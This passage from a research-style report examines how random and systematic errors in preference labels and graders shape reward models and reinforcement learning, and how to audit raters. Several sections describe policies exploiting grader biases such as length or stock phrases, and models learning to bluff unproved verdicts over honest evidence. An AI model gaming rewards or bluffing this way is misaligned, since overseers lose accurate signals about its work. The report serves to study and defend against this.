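Both cleaned datasets would get a perfect score in an accuracy audit, but only the corrected one contains evidence that favours quality over length. Deletion still helps a little, since length fit the original labels better than quality did, and the two fit the remaining 800 equally well. But a model that can fit the data with either rule may well learn to reward length, which is much easier to detect.

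Deleting the wrong labels does far less damage to A's data. About 160 of A's 800 correct labels are on pairs where the better response is shorter, and these remain.

Some methods remove suspect labels automatically. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes training reward models while leaving out a set share of labels that conflicted with the labels on similar text. The researchers flipped some training labels in three datasets and left the test labels unchanged. On one safety dataset, their method reduced the mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.057 and beat 15 other ways of handling wrong labels.

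Pan and colleagues' method assumes that right labels are more consistent with one another than wrong labels are. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail when errors follow the same pattern as clean labels. C's wrong labels are consistent with C's right ones because all of them favour length.

They also used an automatic tool to estimate how many labels in public datasets are wrong. The estimates ranged from 1.4% for a safety dataset to 39% for Anthropic-HH and 48% for SHP. These figures count labels the tool flagged as suspect, so they probably include many that reflect differences of taste rather than errors.

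*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from its content. This is more realistic than using one rate for all pairs, but labels alone can't determine the rate. If 74% of labels favour a response, the true preference could be 90% with 20% of labels flipped, 74% with none flipped, or 10% with 80% flipped. To choose among these, a developer needs trusted answers or an assumption about how raters err.

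Another remedy is to add pairs that separate the cue from quality. Moya and colleagues use *ties*, pairs of equally good responses that differ in the cue, such as length. They choose the winner of each tie at random, so a model that favours the longer response is wrong half the time. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally, so they select the ties on which its scores differ most, or those they calculate will most reduce its reliance on the cue. In their tests, a small selected set worked about as well as a larger random one.

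*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) similarly traces biases such as a preference for length to the training data, and reduces them by adding examples that each target one bias. Either remedy could restore some of what deletion removes from C's dataset. But the developer has to know which cue to target, whereas correcting C's wrong labels works even if nobody has noticed that C follows length.

### Honest errors with a pattern

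An error in a label is *random* if, given the correct label, it doesn't depend on any feature of the item or response, and *systematic* if it does. Raters who toss a coin make random errors and raters who rely on cues such as length make systematic ones, but honest raters can make either kind.

A's slips are random, but the rater who knows that air pressure affects boiling and has the direction backwards makes systematic errors. She will choose the wrong response in pairs about mountains, pressure cookers and vacuum chambers, while judging other subjects well. A reward model can learn her mistake just as it can learn C's preference for length.

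Honest raters can also teach a model to favour length. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, argues that raters' cognitive biases and gaps in knowledge are a major reason why reward models often overweight length or agreement with the user and underweight factual correctness. It adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how well a rater is likely to judge each item. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted formula gave more weight to factuality than existing methods did.

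Raters may also misjudge what the AI system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who believes the car will drive perfectly may sensibly prefer the cliff road, but if training on that preference produces an imperfect driver, the car may go over the edge. In the paper's study with human raters, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. If many raters overestimated the car, their honest labels would be skewed in the same direction.

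What a reward model learns therefore depends more on which items have wrong labels, and whether a feature the model can detect predicts those errors, than on the division between luck and honest error. Scattered guesses and scattered slips have the same effect, while relying on a cue and holding a misconception can each lead the model to learn a false rule.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

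No published experiment appears to compare lucky labels with honest errors at equal accuracy. Researchers have instead corrupted labels by computer and tested whether the pattern of errors matters.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two small reward models on Anthropic-HH after reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. In the smaller model, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were reversed in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one.

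The formula for random flips predicts this kind of result. When about 19% of labels flip, a 90% preference loses half its log-odds, but the same response still wins. Accuracy depends only on which response wins, so an accuracy test can miss a large loss of signal.

Wu's results also show that random errors can do some harm. As the share of reversed labels rose from 0% to 30%, the correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 to 0.29. At 50%, the labels contained no information about quality, yet the model still tended to score longer responses higher. That tendency can't have come from a preference for length in the labels, so it probably came from the model itself. If B guesses on every science question, a reward model may likewise score longer answers to those questions higher.

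In *PaTaRM* (2025), a standard reward model again fell to chance when half of its labels were reversed, but a new type that uses written criteria reached a higher peak score with 10% to 20% of labels reversed than with none. The researchers suggest that a few random errors stopped it from relying on superficial patterns. Wu found the opposite for length, so any benefit probably depends on the type of model.

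In Wu's experiments, label errors changed the smaller model's choices most when they were on close pairs. Wu reversed 30% of labels in three ways and measured how often the model's choices differed from those of a model trained on the original labels. They differed on 20% of test pairs after random reversals, 23% after reversals on the clearest pairs, and 40% after reversals on the closest pairs. Wu suggests that much of what the model learns comes from close pairs.

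Wu's experiment is a better model of raters who share a misconception about difficult questions than of raters who guess. It reversed every label on the closest pairs, whereas someone guessing would get about half of them right. So although raters are probably most likely to guess on close pairs, the result is weaker evidence against lucky guesses than it appears.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) deliberately corrupted an AI judge's verdicts on whether responses met a list of criteria, then measured how close the resulting rewards were to those from clean verdicts. At a corruption level of 20%, the paper's method came out ahead in all 19 comparisons when random errors affected 30% of the criteria. It came out behind in 17 when random errors were spread over all the criteria, and in all 19 when the judge was too lenient in a way that depended on response length. A method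 that handles one pattern of errors well may therefore do badly with another, even at the same nominal rate.

Some systematic errors do little harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels with seven levels, from much worse to much better. When they moved labels by one level, even when they moved every label, the average benchmark score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. When they replaced labels at random, performance gradually declined once they had replaced more than a quarter of them.

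This is because their model learns where one level ends and the next begins. If every rater says "better" instead of "slightly better", the model can move the boundary and keep the same ranking of responses. C's errors, by contrast, depend on length and reverse the ranking of some pairs. Systematic errors therefore predict harm only if they favour some responses over others for the wrong reason.

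An older experiment comes closer to comparing labels of equal accuracy. *Strength from Weakness* (2020) trained image classifiers with extra labels that were about 90% right. In one version, another network supplied the labels, so its mistakes depended on the image. In the other, the mistakes were random. Both sets of labels helped, but test error fell fastest as data grew when the mistakes depended on the image. However, the classifiers also had trusted labels, which could correct a misleading pattern, and many reward models have no trusted labels.

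Studies of *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a capable model learns from a less capable one, help explain when mistakes pass from one model to the other. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compared mistakes that the capable model could easily imitate, random mistakes, and a mixture of the two, and found that the structure of the mistakes mattered as well as their number. According to later theory summarised in *Trust Functions* (2026), the capable model inherits systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows it to correct them.

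*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) works out a simple case with two imaginary worlds. The weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in both, but the model that learns from them has an error of 3 in one world and 6 in the other. The difference depends on whether the largest mistakes follow a pattern that the learning model can represent. A reward model can learn C's rule only if it can detect length. Language models detect length easily, so C's mistakes are the kind that carry over to the reward model.

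In Li and Cai's simulations, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the learning model was 0.70 when errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors show the same gap, and their proofs cover only simple linear learning.

Evidence from real human labels is harder to interpret. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model trained on Anthropic-HH and other data. In 26% of the Anthropic-HH pairs, the model preferred the response that people had rejected, even though it had trained on those pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, as an independent judge, agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had matched that label both before and after this training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with it both times.

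One explanation is that training averaged away some scattered human errors. Another is that the two AI models share a bias, which their agreement can't rule out. Revel and colleagues also found that rewriting responses in a more positive tone made the reward model disagree with people more often, so it had learned to respond to at least one feature nobody intended to reward.

### Tired or distressed raters

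Systematic errors could also come from raters' working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that people who label distressing material for long periods may start to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional reassurance. These raters may be trying hard to judge well, so their mistakes would be honest errors. If many of them work under the same conditions, their mistakes would favor the same kind of response.

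The paper derives what would follow. If a share f of labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the sympathetic response by δ, then:

observed preference = original preference + f × δ

If a shift of 15 percentage points affects 20% of labels, an even preference becomes 53%, and the sympathetic response gains about 0.12 in score. Any number of random flips would have left the preference at 50%. The gain is small for one pair, but it could recur on every prompt about grief or loneliness, and later policy training could magnify it.

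More labels from the same workforce wouldn't remove the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its average size. Averaging wouldn't remove a bias shared by 1,000 independent raters either.

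No one has measured any of this yet. The values for f, δ and the correlation are illustrative, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling rather than from people comparing responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned but not run a pilot study that would compare three versions of one open model to test whether their proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. The study couldn't show that raters' distress caused any difference between the versions.

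A direct test would need records of when each person worked and what they had recently read. It would support the hypothesis if a rater's preference for reassurance rose during a shift and fell after a break, while the prompts stayed similar. Testing the reward model on more labels from the same distressed raters wouldn't reveal the problem, because those labels would have the same skew.

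## How grading errors affect a model trained by reinforcement learning

A reward model learns from a fixed set of pairs. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new responses, a *grader* scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more common. The grader can be an automatic checker, an AI judge or a reward model. If the grader overrates long answers, the policy will produce more of them, so a mistake that was rare when the developer audited the grader can become the grader's most common mistake.

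A grader can also become less accurate because the responses have become more convincing. In their October 2026 review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. That study compared different models rather than following one through training.

### The signal left after random errors

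Suppose a grader pays 1 for each response it accepts and 0 for each one it rejects. A right response earns 1 minus the *false negative rate* on average, which is the share of right responses the grader rejects. A wrong response earns the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong responses the grader accepts. The difference between the two averages is:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

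If the grader accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of right ones, a right response gets an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2, so J is 0.7. The common training method described earlier compares each response's reward with the average for its group. In a large group where 30% of responses are right, the average reward is 0.41, so right responses score +0.49 on average and wrong ones −0.21. A perfect grader would have given +0.70 and −0.30, so the errors reduce both scores to 70% of their correct size. If the developer also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too, the gap between right and wrong responses falls to about 65% of what a perfect grader would produce.

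Ghafouri's score for twin items measures the same quantity, and as with that score, a grader can combine high accuracy with a low J.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds that, for a simplified policy, the result of training depends on the sign of J. If J is positive, the policy improves until it is always right, and random errors only slow its learning. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, it gets steadily worse.

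The delay can be long, though. Late in training, cutting the share of wrong responses to a tenth of its current level multiplies total training time by about 3 with a perfect grader, but by 10 with one that rejects some right responses. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore finish with a worse model. In experiments on Python programs, Rad and colleagues found that accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. The kind of error also matters, even at the same J. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, accuracy at a J of 0.3 ended at 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for a perfect grader.

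The calculation assumes that the grader's errors depend only on whether a response is right. It also assumes that the policy sometimes gives a right response, because training can't reinforce a response that the policy never gives.

### Training with flipped rewards

Several teams have tested how much random error a policy can tolerate. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed all the rewards on a random share of them. With 40% of problems reversed, the model's accuracy on a standard test peaked at 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors and about 5% before training. With 50% reversed, it failed to learn. Both results fit the formula, since J is 0.2 at 40% and zero at 50%.

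Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute its poor tolerance of reward errors to weak reasoning ability, since it also did badly with error-free rewards.

They suggest that Qwen tolerated the errors because responses with wrong answers still contained useful reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded stock phrases that often accompany careful reasoning. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell because the model kept revisiting its conclusions until it ran out of space. Right answers earned rewards only by luck, yet the model still improved almost as much as with correct rewards.

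This result may depend more on Qwen than on the rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 percentage points on the same test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on newer problems. When given the first 60% of each test problem, that model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Random rewards may have helped the Qwen model use what it had memorised, but researchers still disagree about the explanation.

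*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found a similar tolerance in programming. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems and sometimes reversed the test results for the whole group of responses to a problem. With up to 20% of groups reversed, scores late in training stayed within one percentage point of the error-free runs. At 30%, they were about two points lower. The study is small, and its data are compatible with a loss of almost three points at 20%.

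Reversing the rewards of individual responses did more damage than reversing those of whole groups. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals and 0.891 with group reversals, compared with 0.900 without errors. Lv and colleagues had expected individual reversals to matter less. A likely reason they mattered more is that a good policy often gets every response in a group right. Reversing all the rewards in such a group leaves them equal, so the policy doesn't change, but reversing one pushes the policy away from a correct response. Each comparison rests on only a few runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

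### Errors that the policy can exploit

The formula fails when a grader's errors depend on something the policy can control. In a constructed example, one grader, like Rater A, errs at random on 20% of responses, and another, like Rater C, accepts any response above a certain length. At the start of training, 80% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones exceed that length.

| Grader | At the start | Once every response is long |
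|---|---|---|
| Like A: random errors | Accepts 80% of right and 20% of wrong responses, J = 0.6 | Accepts 80% of right and 20% of wrong responses, J = 0.6 |
| Like C: accepts long responses | Accepts 80% of right and 20% of wrong responses, J = 0.6 | Accepts everything, J = 0 |

An audit before training would find that both graders have 80% accuracy and the same J. The second grader rewards length, which may help at first because correct responses are more often long. But the policy can learn to write long responses much more easily than correct ones, and once every response is long, they all earn the same reward and learning stops.

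Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums of decimal numbers, which a program can grade perfectly. They added known errors to the grader and trained two small models that began with about 20% of the sums right. The accuracy figures in the table are the ones Gupta and Joshi give for this experiment:

| Error added to the grader | Effect on the policy |
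|---|---|
| None | Accuracy reaches 85.6% |
| Moderate random errors | Learns more slowly, ends about as accurate |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Learns more slowly, ends about as accurate |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any response with a phrase that accompanies normal working | Stops improving at 64.3% |
| Accepts any response with a phrase that accompanies a faulty method | Accuracy collapses to 0.6% |

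When a grader wrongly rejects correct answers in a certain format, the policy can learn to avoid that format, and its rewards are then correct. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in the language the models normally used. The false negative rate began near 100%, but one model switched to another language and then learned arithmetic. False positives are more dangerous because the policy can earn full rewards for wrong answers. When the grader accepted answers that were only roughly right, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps.

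Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two phrases by how strongly each was associated with correct answers before training. For each phrase, they average the scores a perfect grader would give the responses containing it, with each response scored relative to its group. Common phrases with a positive average tended to make learning stop early, while those with a negative average led to collapse. Rare phrases with a negative average usually became rarer and did no harm.

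A lucky cue would start with a positive average, so these results suggest that a grader relying on one would stall the policy more often than ruin it. The risk of ruining it is greater if the cue later accompanies worse responses, as length did in Rater C's second batch.

A low error rate at the start did not prevent bad results. In one test, the researchers halved the range of nearly right answers that the grader accepted, so that it accepted errors in only one direction. The grader made fewer mistakes at first, but the policies ended up worse, apparently because they learned to overestimate or underestimate. Using a perfect grader on one training step in ten largely fixed the cases where learning had stalled, but preventing a collapse required a perfect grader on every second step.

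Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Some systematic errors aren't exploitable. In one study they cite, incomplete tests raised a policy's rewards by about 8 points but hardly affected its accuracy on new problems. In another, researchers planted eight biases in AI judges. Policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

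The review's main conclusion, that the kind of error matters more than its rate, fits these results well. But 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and several central findings rest on a single run.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

A checker can work perfectly and still give wrong rewards if its answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined an earlier claim that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from a key made up entirely of its own wrong answers as from a correct key. They found that 16.4% of those answers were right and had been mislabeled, often because a problem had more than one valid answer or the answer was in an unusual format.

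They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. The model scored about 9 points lower on the same standard test than when it trained on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Across several tests, the loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answer key was wrong to 9.8 points when all of it was wrong.

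The model already tended to make the mistakes that the wrong answer key rewarded, so its average reward was 149% higher than with the correct key. Training reinforced these mistakes and made the model less likely to try other approaches. When half the key was wrong, five modified training methods failed to make up for the lost performance, including one designed for unreliable rewards and given the true error rates.

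These findings and the ones showing that training tolerates grading errors conflict less than the titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues chose new groups to flip each time the model saw a problem, so a problem that received a false reward once usually received a correct one the next time. Random flips also spread false rewards over many different wrong answers, while a wrong answer key rewards the same one every time.

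*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) adds that a wrong answer in the key is reinforced only if the model can produce it. If no response matches the key, every response earns the same reward and training changes nothing. Wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes are therefore particularly harmful. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when Zhu and Kang used random numbers as answers, which a model would rarely match, accuracy still fell below its level before training.

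The amount of error matters too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct answers with a model's most frequent mistakes. In most tests, results stayed close to error-free training when up to 30% of answers were wrong. Llama learned the wrong answers almost as quickly as the right ones, while Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science even when 70% were wrong. Zhu and Kang also found only small losses at low error rates, so the disagreement is partly about how large a loss counts as destructive.

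Zhu and Kang's other experiment is more relevant to human labels. It used a public dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries. The team checked 600 of these queries and found that 372, or 62%, contained errors. Five models trained on the original queries were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. Many of the errors were probably honest mistakes, since the questions were often ambiguous and the databases complicated. But the study didn't compare them with random errors at the same rate, so it can't show which do more harm.

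### Paying for evidence or paying at random

The experiment closest to the question of lucky rewards is *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, November 2026), which examined tasks in which a checker can confirm only one of the two possible verdicts. For example, someone can prove that a program has a bug by giving a *counterexample*, an input on which the program fails, but can't prove by testing that a program is correct. If training rewards an unproved verdict of "correct", a model can earn that reward on a faulty program by bluffing.

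The study used paired items, one correct and one faulty. In one pair, the correct program calculates the nth term of an arithmetic progression with first term a and step d as a + (n − 1)d, while the faulty program uses a + (n − 2)d. When a = 1, d = 2 and n = 5, the correct program returns 9 and the faulty one returns 7, which proves the bug.

The main experiments used logic puzzles with the same structure. In a simplified example, A and B are given, A and B together imply C, and C implies D. The model has to say whether D follows. In the twin, the last rule is instead that F implies D, and nothing implies F, so D doesn't follow. The twins have the same length and number of rules. To prove that D doesn't follow, the model lists everything that does, and a checker verifies the list.

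On the altered puzzles, claiming that D follows is a bluff that always pays an amount b. The honest verdict pays r if the supporting list is valid, which happens with probability p. Since training favours responses that earn more than their group's average, it should favour honesty when:

p × r / b > 1

This left side is the *payoff ratio*. On the easier puzzles, the model's lists were valid 77% of the time before training. At a payoff ratio of 0.95, if a bluff earns a reward of 1, a valid list earns about 1.23 and an honest attempt earns 0.95 on average, slightly less than a bluff.

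Bottman and Oblomkov then compared two rewards. The *checked* reward paid r only for a valid list. The *random-pay* reward ignored the list and paid r for 77% of honest verdicts, chosen at random. The average payment was the same at the start. The table shows how honest the models were at the end, measured as the share of altered puzzles on which they gave the honest verdict:

| Puzzles and payoff ratio | Checked reward | Random pay |
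|---|---|---|
| Easier, 1.07 | Both runs stayed honest | The one run stayed honest |
| Easier, 0.95 | All four runs recovered, to 68–85% | All four runs collapsed |
| Easier, 0.93 | One of two runs recovered | The one run collapsed |
| Harder, 0.92 | Three runs ended at 20–47% | Three runs ended at 0–0.2% |

In the checked runs at 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering. Meanwhile, the share of valid lists rose from 77% to about 86%, which raised the average reward for an honest attempt from 0.95 to about 1.06 and made honesty the better choice. Nearly all the improvement came from the model getting better at the lists, not from giving up on hard puzzles.

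When rewards were random, a valid list received no more reward than an invalid one, so training did not push the model to improve. Its success rate stayed near 77%, bluffing continued to receive more reward than honest attempts, and honest attempts disappeared. The checked reward has a J of 1 for telling valid lists from invalid ones, and the random reward has a J of zero.

Checking made a difference only near the threshold. At 1.07, random rewards were enough to keep the model honest. At 0.80, checked runs collapsed too, because honest attempts disappeared before the model could improve. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between the model's improvement and the loss of honest attempts. Before running the harder puzzles at 0.92, they predicted that each checked run would have only a 4% to 13% chance of improving in time, and none did. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the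 threshold, five checked runs and no random-reward runs survived, a difference that would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time.

The twins also affected each other. On the unaltered puzzles, "D follows" is the right answer, and learning to say so made the model more likely to say it on the altered ones as well. The full condition for a training step to favour honesty is therefore:

p × r / b > 1 + κ

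Here κ is the strength of the pull from the other twins, and p puts more weight on puzzles where the model still gives both verdicts. The pull is strong at first and fades as the model settles on the right answer for the unaltered puzzles. Even above the threshold, at payoff ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, checked runs dropped from 99% honesty to between 84% and 94% before rising again.

Raising the reward for honesty too far caused the opposite mistake. At a payoff ratio of 3, two programming models began to report bugs that weren't there. After 100 steps, they labelled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. On the harder puzzles, it worked better to reward the model first for valid evidence alone, then lower the payoff ratio to the level that had caused trouble earlier. Three such runs ended at 78% to 82% honesty.

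Models that collapsed kept the ability to tell the twins apart. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity before reinforcement learning, and the classifier could still separate the two kinds of puzzle after the collapse. Like Ingrid, the model didn't base its verdict on the good evidence it had.

The random reward and the checked reward had the same average but weren't equally accurate. On the easier puzzles, the random reward would agree with the checker on about 65% of honest attempts at the start (0.77² + 0.23²). An audit of the lists would quickly expose the random reward, but an audit of the verdicts alone would not, because every honest verdict rewarded on an altered puzzle was right. The experiment therefore supports checking the evidence behind a verdict, but it doesn't show that two equally accurate graders can have opposite effects.

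Labels for single steps of reasoning can also depend on luck. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common automatic labeling method that credits a wrong step if the model later corrects itself and reaches the right answer.

The models in Bottman and Oblomkov's study had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps. The tasks were logic puzzles, short programs and school mathematics. Most importantly, the study tested lucky rewards, not lucky labels from people.

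### From automatic graders to human feedback

Random rewards resemble those from a rater who guesses every time. Rater B, who knows 60% of answers and guesses the rest, would accept 80% of right responses and 20% of wrong ones, so J, the difference between these rates, is 0.6. B's rewards would still encourage improvement, but at 60% of full strength. If B knows every subject except science, J is 1 on other subjects and zero on science, so the policy has no incentive to improve its science answers.

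Developers usually use human labels to train a reward model, which then scores the policy's responses. A trained reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so its errors are systematic even if they began as random mistakes by raters. Experiments in which researchers flip rewards independently at each step therefore probably make human feedback look safer than it is. The policy can exploit the reward model's errors only if they follow a pattern it can find, such as a preference for length.

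Lv and colleagues tested reward models trained on human preferences from HelpSteer3. A policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model beat one trained with a 75% accurate model by a net 4% of comparisons, and one trained with a 65% accurate model by a net 25%. Accuracy clearly mattered, but it wasn't the only difference between the reward models, because the less accurate ones also gave scores that were closer together. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for AI judges. Judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it.

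Developers can also collect new labels on the current policy's responses, so people can catch mistakes that the reward model misses. But people's error rates also change with the policy. If the evaluators in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues accepted correct programs as often after training as before, their J on programs fell by 0.18. J may be undefined for contested questions of value, because nobody can sort the responses into right and wrong.

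The comparison between bluffing and honest attempts may apply more directly to human feedback. Suppose raters approve 80% of confident answers they cannot check. The policy can also give answers with checkable evidence, but only 70% of these are right. If raters approve all the right ones and no others, training will at first favour the confident answers, though the policy may still learn to give good evidence more than 80% of the time before it stops giving checkable answers. If raters instead approve 70% of the checkable answers without reading the evidence, better evidence would not earn more approval. No one seems to have tested this with human raters, who might also become more suspicious as they see more confident answers.

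## Designing an audit that measures warrant

An audit of warrant would combine ordinary gold questions with repeats, twin items and a sample of written reasons. No published audit of raters appears to use all four together, but researchers have tried most of them separately. A developer could proceed like this:

1. List the types of item the rater will meet in use, such as physics answers and short programs, before looking at any labels.
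2. Draw about 100 gold questions from recent work, spread across those types.
3. Show each question again at least two weeks later.
4. At another time, show a twin of each question in which the right answer is reversed and the length of the responses is unchanged.
5. Ask for written reasons on 20 other items, since having to explain a choice may change how carefully the rater makes it.
6. Report every result separately, with its margin of error.

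### Choosing gold questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that gold questions should look like ordinary items and have answers that are certain. The researchers recommend using a few tens of questions, up to about a hundred. In a test with 90 raters, they compared such questions with obvious checks like "Please select the first option". Raters who got every gold question right did better on the other items than raters who missed one, and the gap was wider when the gold questions looked ordinary.

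To find questions with certain answers, they suggest having experts check the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. This could bias an audit of warrant. If the model is confident partly because the better response is longer, rater C will score well on these questions just by picking the longer response.

Gold questions, which have known answers, can be too easy to separate good workers from poor ones. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) examined logs from a search engine company's labelling platform and found that good workers clearly outperformed poor ones on harder tasks but hardly at all on easy ones. The most useful gold questions are hard to judge but have a settled answer, such as whether a program is correct when a test has confirmed that it contains a subtle bug.

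### A profile of three raters

In a constructed audit, raters A, B and C each judge 100 gold questions, their repeats and their twins. A slips at random on 20% of items. B knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, and if B knows one twin, B also knows the other. The table shows the results if each rater performs exactly as expected, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
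| Right on the first pass | 80% (71–87%) | 80% (71–87%) | 80% (71–87%) |
| Same label on both passes | 68% (58–76%) | 80% (71–87%) | 100% (96–100%) |
| Both twins right | 64% (54–73%) | 70% (60–78%) | 0% (0–4%) |
| Only one twin right | 32% | 20% | 100% |
| Both twins wrong | 4% | 10% | 0% |

A's figures are what any rater with 80% accuracy would get if the errors were random. Such a rater gives the same label twice by being right both times (64%) or wrong both times (4%). B does better on both repeats and twins because B makes errors only on items B doesn't know. C does much better on repeats and much worse on twins, so something other than the right answer must be determining C's labels.

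Twins also distinguish C from a rater with a misconception. Suppose a fourth rater judges 80% of topics perfectly but has the facts backwards on the rest. Like C, she is 80% accurate and always repeats her labels. But she gets both twins right in 80% of pairs and both wrong in 20%, so her labels, unlike C's, depend on the facts. She needs to be taught the correct physics rather than warned about length.

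Consistency alone would rank C first and A last. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring raters by how often they repeat their own labels. Their model assumes that a rater either judges an item carefully or picks at random, so C's perfect consistency would count as perfect care. They designed the test for matters of taste, where it avoids penalising unusual preferences. But for factual labels, a bonus based on consistency would pay C the most.

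Overall accuracy can also improve while raters become less useful. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments on 3,957 items, with and without help from AI models. With one kind of help, the accuracy of panels of three raters rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on the items that the AI model got wrong by itself, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, so they corrected fewer of the model's mistakes. The comparison was observational, so the help may not have caused the whole change.

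### How many items an audit needs

The usual 95% margin of error for a share p measured on n items is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 80% accuracy on 100 items, the margin is about 8 percentage points. For C's twins, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is clearly wrong after only 100 pairs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that, in simulations with 100 items, the formula's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or Wilson intervals, which the table uses.

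An audit needs few items to detect extreme cases. If an auditor investigates anyone who gets both twins right in fewer than three of ten pairs, C is certain to be caught and A has only a 0.6% chance of being wrongly suspected. But a rater who follows length on half the pairs and judges like A on the rest has only a 33% chance of being caught, so passing a ten-pair audit doesn't rule out partial reliance on length.

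Telling A from B takes longer. An auditor needs about 110 repeats or about 490 twin pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing their agreement rates, so repeats are the better test for this purpose.

Checking ordinary preference labels against an expert can take even more work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues estimated that on three preference datasets, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels to tell whether one rater was working carefully, because many of the pairs were close calls on which careful raters also disagree. The number was much smaller for a fourth dataset with clearer preferences.

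One rater's results by item type will be rough. With five types and 20 questions of each, a score of 16 out of 20 has an interval of 58% to 92%. The developer can pool results across raters to learn which types cause trouble, but labels from the same rater tend to be right or wrong together, so they count as fewer independent labels, like those from the grouped raters in the calculation by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. Suppose labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05 and the developer can afford 1,000 labels. The margin for average accuracy is about 3.5 percentage points with 50 raters judging 20 items each, and about 6 with ten raters judging 100 items each. Spreading the labels over many raters gives a better estimate for the pool but a poor one for each individual.

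### Paying raters not to guess

To discourage guessing, a developer can offer a "cannot tell" option worth 0 points, give 1 point for a right label and take away c points for a wrong one. A rater whose confidence in an answer is p can expect:

expected score = p − c(1 − p)

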